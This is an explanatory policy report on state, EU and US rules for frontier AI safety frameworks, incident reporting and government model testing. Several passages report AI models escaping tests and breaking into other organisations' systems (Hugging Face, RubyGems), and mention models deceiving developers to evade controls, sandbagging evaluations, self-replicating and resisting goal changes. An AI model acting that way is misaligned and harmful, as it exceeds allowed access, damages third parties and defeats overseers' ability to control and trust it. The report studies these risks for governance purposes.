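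A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects. These include the capability thresholds it uses, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the danger that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Four of METR's five components of an RSP are recognisable in the list: limits, protections, evaluation and accountability. The fifth, a readiness to pause, is missing. The closest requirement is that the company describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

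Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A smaller company's report can be basic, with the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

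Models can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used them, so California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses. Both the summaries and incident reports are confidential.

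A company must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is someone stealing, altering or gaining access to a model's weights, if this leads to a death or injury. The second is a loss of control that leads to a death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under this definition, a company would not have to tell the state that a model's weights had been stolen until somebody was hurt, however dangerous the model was.

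SB 53's whistleblower rules forbid retaliation against an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what they have done about each complaint. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) traces this limit to late amendments. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct, but it is of limited help because a company can do something very dangerous without breaking SB 53.

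Only the attorney general can sue for the fines. They apply to missing or deficient documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements, and a large developer's failure to follow its own framework.

### When a company wants to drop a safeguard

Suppose a company has promised in its framework not to release a model that passes a biology test until its classifiers block 99 per cent of dangerous requests. The classifiers block only 90 per cent, and a competitor is about to launch. If the company releases the model anyway, it breaks its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

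If the company first changes the figure to 90, it has probably broken no rule. SB 53 requires it to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification, so "our competitors do not do this" would seem to be enough, and no official can reject the change. On a literal reading, the company could amend its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the amendment four weeks later. The framework must still cover all ten subjects, but the company could promise less on each.

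This is close to what happened at Anthropic in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the RSP dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic published its reasons with the new version, so it would have satisfied the amendment rule a month before the deadline.

The rule may not have applied to the RSP. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the statute. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, with tiers of capability and the company's approach to safeguards for each. Anthropic described the RSP as its voluntary policy, which might go beyond the law or differ from it. A prosecutor could argue that the RSP is also a framework, since SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, not its title. Even if that argument succeeded, Anthropic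 had already met the rule.

While Anthropic rewrote the RSP, SB 53 still required it to keep a published framework on the ten subjects and to follow its compliance framework until it amended that too. Anthropic also had to keep publishing transparency reports and sending California its summaries on internal use, and it could not make materially misleading statements about how it managed catastrophic risk. None of these duties required Anthropic to keep its promise to pause, or its commitment to security against theft by state-level attackers, which version 3.0 turned into a recommendation.

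The ban on misleading statements may have made it harder for companies to keep a pause commitment in writing. It covers everything a developer tells the public about managing catastrophic risk, including promises in voluntary documents. A company that publicly promises to pause but privately doubts that it will runs a legal risk, which it can end simply by deleting the promise. Williams and Freund had worried that a company with a pause commitment and an exception would be tempted to understate the danger of its models, and SB 53 makes doing so legally riskier. But a legislature that wanted companies to keep ambitious promises would have made them harder to withdraw, perhaps by requiring notice before a change or the consent of an outside body.

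### The first year

Outsiders know little about how SB 53 has worked. Companies post their frameworks on their websites and do not have to file them with the state, so the law produces no official list of which companies have one. Incident reports are exempt from the public-records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual summary with anonymised totals, and the attorney general must send one on whistleblower reports.

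In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The state took the view that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That view is understandable under the law's definition, since nobody died, the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, and a model can break into another company without deceiving its own developer. SB 1047 had defined an incident much more widely, including cases where a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The break-in would probably have met that definition, which would have given OpenAI 72 hours to report it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho's publication that Newsom should have gone with SB 1047.

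The threshold for a catastrophe is lower in these laws than in the founding papers, but it does not produce many reports because the duty to report most incidents begins only after harm has occurred, when a warning is less useful.

The best-known accusation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI had violated its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group said the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which it said were missing. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were required only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but admitted the wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows that, under the law, a company writes the rule it must follow, benefits from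 any vagueness in it and is the first to interpret it.

Enforcement of SB 53 is weak because the law provides for no inspectors. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), predicted that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, adds that state laws do not specify what investigation should follow an incident report or what evidence a developer must keep. Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in is the most prominent action against a developer so far. SB 53 is of limited use to him because it sets no security standard of its own. Under the act, he would need to show that OpenAI departed from its published framework or misdescribed it.

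Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more patient in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out the law. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws, since acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed. Still, they list some striking open questions for a law in its eleventh month, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. They also think California needs to ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

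### What the law adds to voluntary practice

Many critics say SB 53 describes what the leading companies were already doing. The legislature partly agreed, acknowledging in its findings that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice before the law required them. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, could meet it largely by repackaging its existing policies.

The legislature answered that not every company reported consistently or in enough detail. John Bailey makes a similar case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and values it for holding developers to their safety commitments. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, who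 sponsored New York's law in the state assembly, compares such laws to the state's data-security rules. When companies competed by cutting corners on security, the state set a minimum standard, and its attorney general has won settlements from firms that fell below it.

xAI shows what the law can change. Grok 4 was well above California's compute threshold, so xAI could not legally repeat its release today without a transparency report. This is a real gain for a practice that was previously voluntary. But SB 53 would still let xAI strip the capability thresholds from its framework, as it did in August 2025, if it published a reason.

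SB 53 binds careless companies at the frontier, but it mostly does not bind the companies behind the frontier, which had done the least on safety. Mistral had not published its promised framework by late 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that neither its models nor DeepSeek's came near California's threshold.

The fines are also small. For the smallest company in the "large" category, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending that much on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. The fine would not deter a company that expects to gain even a day's advantage from breaking its framework. The company might care more about a public court case, especially if it wants to sell shares or win government contracts. Employees who object to a broken promise can also now call it illegal. These pressures seem more likely than the fine to change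 conduct, though they are hard to measure and SB 53's first year offers no clear example.

### New York and Illinois

New York retreated as California had, but within a single statute. The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 went beyond transparency. Developers would have had to implement "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disasters that killed over 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage, according to a defence of the bill by LawAI, a legal research institute. The text published in Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026) allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation.

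By April 2026, before any of that version took effect, the legislature had replaced it with one much closer to California's law. The new New York State Senate text copies a sentence from California's findings about collective safety depending partly on developers taking due care, changing little more than a conjunction. It also replaces the condition that a model's compute cost more than $100 million with California's revenue test, which at least stops the effective threshold from rising as compute gets cheaper.

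Some of New York's changes improve on California's law. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York also requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs. The law also gives a new office the power to make rules, which no Californian agency has over frameworks. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the office's registration portal opened on 10 November and that incident reports will be secret in New York, as in California.

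Illinois restored the audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the act as the first state law to require a developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the framework and audit duties take effect later than most of the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* dates the audits to January 2028.

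| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement and fee | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

An Illinois auditor will check whether the company complied with its obligations, not whether its models are safe, so a company with a vague framework could pass every year. The audit still closes part of the gap that ARI described, because someone outside the company will look at its records without waiting for a scandal. It will also create paid work for auditors, who will then have a reason to defend the law. Hacker's work on welfare states suggests that having such a group makes repeal harder, and compute reporting had none.

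### Pressure from Washington

The states passed these laws while the federal government was trying to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. An attempt to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill failed that autumn. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. The order can't repeal the three state laws, which only Congress or the courts could remove.

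SB 53 defers to federal authority in several ways. It does not apply where federal law preempts it, and a company can meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule if the Office of Emergency Services accepts that rule. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. This exception could matter a good deal, because the government could use a contract to override parts of the law without asking Congress. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from making their own rules on the subject.

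The state laws also face the threat of being replaced by a similar federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes two federal proposals from early June 2026: a draft called the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating, and a blueprint published by OpenAI. According to an analysis by LawAI, the draft would impose transparency and incident-reporting duties like those of SB 53. It would add regular checks by independent organisations and give the federal testing centre $100 million a year to administer both. Such a law could be stronger than the state laws it replaced. A weaker one could preserve the frameworks but stop states from improving on them, which ARI feared would happen if SB 53 became the national standard.

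This approach has kept spreading. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. If they do, California, New York and Illinois could set the rules for the country.

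### SB 1047's provisions return

In September 2026 Newsom directed state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, including the "kill switch" he had vetoed two years earlier, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. His order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security. He had already signed a law that month, apparently SB 813, that sets up a system for certifying independent organisations to review AI models. The law regulates these auditors' independence, but California still has no law that requires a frontier developer to hire one.

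The Governor of California announced the agencies' recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting and limits on recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). They would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, whereas SB 1047 would have required the developer to be able to shut a model down. The state probably needs both powers, because a shutdown order is of little use if the developer cannot carry it out.

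State assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December, the same day as SB 27. Mowshowitz summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". The bill would place outside evaluators inside the companies, provide for emergency shutdowns, raise the penalties and create a state centre for frontier AI preparedness. It would also count recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, the European figure. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates, the lower threshold would have raised the number of models covered from two to 33.

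AB 1 could fix the main weakness of SB 53, since an evaluator inside the company would see a safeguard removed before the public learned of it. The minimum standards in the final bill will determine whether the company could still remove the safeguard. The bill's prospects look good, since the speaker of the assembly is a co-author, Bonta's department is a sponsor, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January. Mowshowitz also quotes individual researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support the bill, though they were not stating their employers' positions. Other bills introduced that day include SB 11, an outright moratorium.

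### Access in Sacramento

The originators of frontier safety frameworks lost influence in Washington in 2025, but a comparable loss in California is hard to find. Few of the people who shaped SB 53 had signed the founding papers. They mostly came from research institutes and advocacy groups close to the originators, and have since moved into more influential positions. Singer and colleagues disclose that Michael Chen, a co-author of the Carnegie guide, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the 2025 California report, has joined Anthropic. Two more, Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, are at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Dean Ball, who advised on the guide, has joined OpenAI.

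Companies also had access. Illinois legislators amended the bill to meet concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a safety advocacy group that had also sponsored SB 53. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the changes clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect proprietary information. These clarifications look sensible. The amendments also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue.

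Because so many of the frameworks' supporters stayed involved, the state laws do not test whether frameworks survive without them. But access was not enough to protect the strongest provisions. Advocates still had it when California gave up audits, shutdown capability and the duty of care, and when New York repealed its safeguards before they took effect. Several of these ideas were considered again only after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems.

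## The EU code of practice for the largest models

The EU's code of practice forbids the companies that have signed it from releasing a model whose risks they themselves consider unacceptable, which none of the three state laws does. The regulator behind the code can also inspect a model and take it off the European market.

### From the AI Act to the code

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Article 55 requires the provider (the Act's word for the developer) of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much.

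The code, published by the European Commission on 10 July 2025, fills in these details. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. Signing is voluntary. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that follows the code can use it to show compliance with less paperwork, while other companies must prove their compliance another way. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

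The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order safeguards and have a model restricted or recalled. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

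### Who wrote it

Nine independent experts wrote the chapter as chairs and vice-chairs of three working groups, on risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance. Two of them were originators. Yoshua Bengio chaired the technical safeguards group, and Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of the governance group. Another vice-chair, Marta Ziosi, later co-wrote the Carnegie guide to California's SB 53.

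The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. They took comments through a survey, workshops with providers and working-group meetings, according to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies could therefore argue over every clause, but the chairs decided what to write. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that even passages the experts had left alone might change.

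The list of risks changed most. The first draft named six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The final text has four that every signatory must assess. It lists automated AI research as a possible cause of loss of control, and discrimination only as an example of what a company might consider. Several members of the European Parliament objected when the third draft made risks like discrimination optional.

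Loss of control stayed on the list and became more specific. The first draft had a single line about powerful autonomous AI that nobody can control. The final version covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists causes such as self-replication, deception and resistance to having its goals changed. It also keeps the first draft's call for independent testing before release, with two exceptions. The drafting narrowed the code towards the catastrophic risks that the originators cared about most. Bengio's and Anderljung's presence may help explain this, though companies also had reason to prefer a shorter list.

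### What a signatory must do

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which is recognisably a responsible scaling policy (RSP). It must approve the framework internally at least two weeks before releasing the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. In the framework, the company must forecast when its models will reach the next level of danger. At least once a year, it must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has broken it, much as Anthropic did after the first year of its own RSP.

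Next the company identifies the four compulsory risks and has to look for others, for example to public health or fundamental rights. The chapter lists 14 capabilities that could be sources of risk, and eight of the nine from Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 paper are easy to recognise among them. Shevlane and colleagues also distinguished what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, and Samwald and colleagues do the same by listing "capabilities" and "propensities" separately.

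The code's evaluations come from the same paper, but the code gives far more detail on how to do them well. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as a likely attacker would, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They should get the model version with the fewest safeguards, and 20 business days is an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. These details address a problem Anthropic had found in its own first-year review, where some of its tests missed basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.

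The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would need. This is METR's if-then commitment in regulatory language. The company must also add a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. The code sets no fixed size for this margin and requires only that it be "appropriate". Anthropic had dropped its own fixed margin nine months before the code came out.

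Safeguards against misuse have to withstand jailbreaks and similar attacks. Safeguards against theft must at least protect the model from a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and €1 million to spend. They must also protect against insiders, including senior staff, planted spies and the model itself. As written, this is broader than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which excludes sophisticated insiders. But a model is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one.

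Independent external evaluators must test the model too, unless it is no more dangerous than one already assessed or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. If it has found none, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. After release, it must give outside researchers free access, and it cannot normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Companies had rarely made such definite commitments in their voluntary frameworks.

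Companies put all of this into a Model Report and send it to the AI Office by the day of release. They must explain why the risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation fail, and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office does not have to approve the report. If the office thinks a company is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, provided the company sends an interim one first. Companies need to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so the public may see much less than the office does.

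The rules on internal responsibility come more from banks and other regulated industries than from RSPs. Signatories have to separate the people who manage a risk from those who monitor it and those who check the whole process. This addresses the weakness in internal audit that Stelling and colleagues had found. In October 2026 the European Commission published a legal study of these rules, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, with a checklist for companies.

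Finally, companies must report serious incidents by a deadline that depends on the harm. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or rights. The five-day rule covers stolen weights, cyberattacks and a model that copies itself out of the company's systems. It applies even if nobody is hurt, which makes it stricter than California's rule on stolen weights.

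### What the code requires after a company drops its pause

Under the code, a signatory may develop, sell or use a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. Anthropic signed the code in 2025, then removed a very similar promise from its own policy in February 2026. It is still a signatory, so the code's version still applies to it.

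The weakness is in the word "determined", because the company makes that determination using tiers and criteria it wrote. A company that wanted to avoid a pause could set the limit high enough for its next model to pass.

| | Anthropic's RSP, version 3.4 | California, SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit on risk | The company | The company | The company |
| If a model exceeds it | Follow the company's plans and report; delay in two cases | Follow the company's framework | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
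| Changing the rules | Publish by the day the change takes effect | Publish with reasons within 30 days | Send to the AI Office, with reasons, within five business days |
| Who can object | Outside reviewers, who cannot block a release | The attorney general, if the company breaks its framework or misleads the public | The AI Office, which can test the model and order measures |

The company in the Californian example promised that its classifiers would block 99 per cent of dangerous biology requests, then found that they blocked only 90. In Europe it could also lower the promised figure to 90, but it would have to explain to the AI Office why letting through ten times as many dangerous requests (10 per cent instead of 1) still keeps the risk acceptable, with a margin for error. "Our competitors do not do this" would be a poor answer, because the code is about the risk from the company's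 own model, though the code does not clearly rule that answer out.

For Anthropic, the difference matters most in a close race with a careless rival. Its own policy does not commit it to delaying in that situation, but the code makes no exception for it. If Anthropic released a model in Europe that could automate AI research, its Model Report would have to justify the loss-of-control risk. The company would then be under pressure to conclude that the risk was acceptable, as Williams and Freund had feared.

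The code limits this freedom by requiring frameworks to be "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. But best practice means whatever methods the providers of these models accept as the best, so if several leading companies relax their limits together, the standard that the AI Office uses to judge them may fall too. The code obliges a company to defend its decision to go ahead, but this can lead to a pause only if the AI Office is willing to reject a bad defence. The office will usually have to do that after release, when a recall would anger customers.

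### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and Mistral. Many of the others are small and have no model large enough for the safety chapter to matter. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba still have to comply with the Act if they offer models that large in the EU, but they have not promised to hold back a model whose risk they judge unacceptable. Article 55 only requires them to "assess and mitigate" the risk.

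The code did cover companies that had neglected their voluntary promises. Mistral has two models above the European threshold, so it must now give the AI Office the kind of framework it had failed to publish. xAI's published framework has no capability thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement for measurable tiers. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI has given the office a better one.

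When the code came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought it might shape expectations for frontier AI elsewhere. The companies' behaviour shows some sign of this. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work matches the code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

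The AI Office used its new powers within about three weeks. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the office wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor models after release. These subjects all come from the code. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

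In October the office turned to the summer's break-ins, in which OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests covered, among other subjects, whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

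Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption puts such tests outside the office's authority. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, because the Act is a product law built around the moment of sale.

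The code follows the Commission's view, since signatories accept that they must manage risk during development too. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Commission's legal powers. If the exemption is as wide as some lawyers think, the part of the code that covers models before release depends on the companies' goodwill. This would be a serious gap, because a model can break into other companies' systems, or have its weights stolen, before it goes on sale. The exemption seems weaker when another version of the model being tested is already on sale.

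Incident reporting has also had a mixed start. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in, which California had judged too minor for SB 53. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. Euractiv adds that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, damage to health or property, disrupted infrastructure and violated rights, but does not mention cyberattacks. Only the code mentions them, so a company that has not signed the code could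 more easily avoid reporting one. In late November, Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, still found that companies decide how, when and what to report after such escapes.

The only known enforcement up to early December was requests for information. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called them a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. The office opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers when its powers took effect in August, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Its 36-person evaluation unit still has to read the reports of every company above the threshold.

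### Simplification and harmonised standards

The EU's simplification package, the AI Omnibus, has so far not changed these duties. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Yicai. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late.

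Late standards matter here because the Act lets providers rely on the code only until a European harmonised standard replaces it. A harmonised standard is a technical document that the EU's standards organisations write at the Commission's request. It has more legal force than the code because the law presumes that a company following it complies with the duties it covers. If standards for the largest models take as long as those for high-risk systems, the code could remain in use for years, and its text may need revising well before a standard replaces it.

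Nine independent experts wrote the code's safety chapter, and companies could only comment. In a standards committee, delegates from national standards bodies write the text and seek consensus, and many of them work for companies or consultancies. Large firms can pay people to attend years of meetings, but few academics or campaigners can. The originators would have to join as ordinary members, if they took part at all, so the move from the code to standards could be their first real loss of access in the European case.

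Such a committee would probably preserve much of the code. Engineers and auditors are good at specifying how to run a test, who should sign off on a risk and what records to keep, and auditors would gain work from clear rules. Companies that already do these things would also want their rivals to pay for them. The parts most at risk are those that can stop or delay a product: the ban on proceeding with unacceptable risk, compulsory external evaluation and the minimum time for tests. A committee working by consensus could turn each of these into a recommendation without anyone voting to remove it. General risk-management standards usually let organisations choose their own risk criteria, so the committee would have a precedent for making these requirements optional.

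Dilution is avoidable, because a harmonised standard has no legal effect until the Commission accepts it, and the Commission can refuse one that does not meet the Act's requirements. But Article 55 does not explicitly ban a company from proceeding when it considers a risk unacceptable. An official who wanted to keep that ban would have to argue that a company cannot "mitigate" such a risk while going ahead anyway. That reading is reasonable, though it would help if the Commission included it in its request to the standards bodies before drafting began.

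## Dangerous-capability testing by the US government

The US government has had its own office for testing frontier models since late 2023 and has renamed it twice. Unlike the EU's AI Office, it cannot demand a model or take one off the market, so it tests only the models that companies agree to hand over. President Trump kept the office when he revoked Executive Order 14110, and in June 2026 he signed his own order on testing models before release. His administration distrusted many of the people who had proposed such tests, so this case is better evidence than most of whether the idea can last without them.

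### One office, three names

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its first director was Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised President Biden on economic policy, and Paul Christiano, one of the originators, ran its work on AI safety. The institute was meant to develop ways to measure the dangers of advanced models and then test for them. No law required companies to take part, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in August 2024. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had published test results for one model from each company.

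In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Robertson described a shift away from overall safety and a promise to "ensure US dominance" of AI standards (*US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*). The department named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to focus on, but left out loss of control, one of the originators' main worries. The centre kept its two agreements but has since renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

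By early November 2026, the testing office had taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, presumably because of Executive Order 14434. Trump signed the order on 29 September, and it directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NASA cites it in an updated explainer, *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024).

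| | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in use | November 2023 to June 2025 | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | By November 2026 |
| Leaders | Elizabeth Kelly, until February 2025 | From April 2026: Collin Burns for a few days, Chris Fall for three months, then Arvind Raman (acting) | Arvind Raman (acting) |
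| Testing agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | No reported change |
| Public results | Tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models | Evaluations of DeepSeek's models, among others, until June 2026 | None |

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, but accounts differ on how he lost the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. According to the Washington Post, as summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had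 been fighting bitterly with the administration. Burns had not signed the founding papers, but he came from two of the companies where many of their authors had worked.

Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). It had not named one by November, when NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still filling in.

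The centre also has a small budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The draft Great American AI Act would raise the centre's budget tenfold.

### How a test before release works

A company first signs an agreement with the centre, as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements provide for pre-release evaluations and other research. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that the centre can assess models after release, and that developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.

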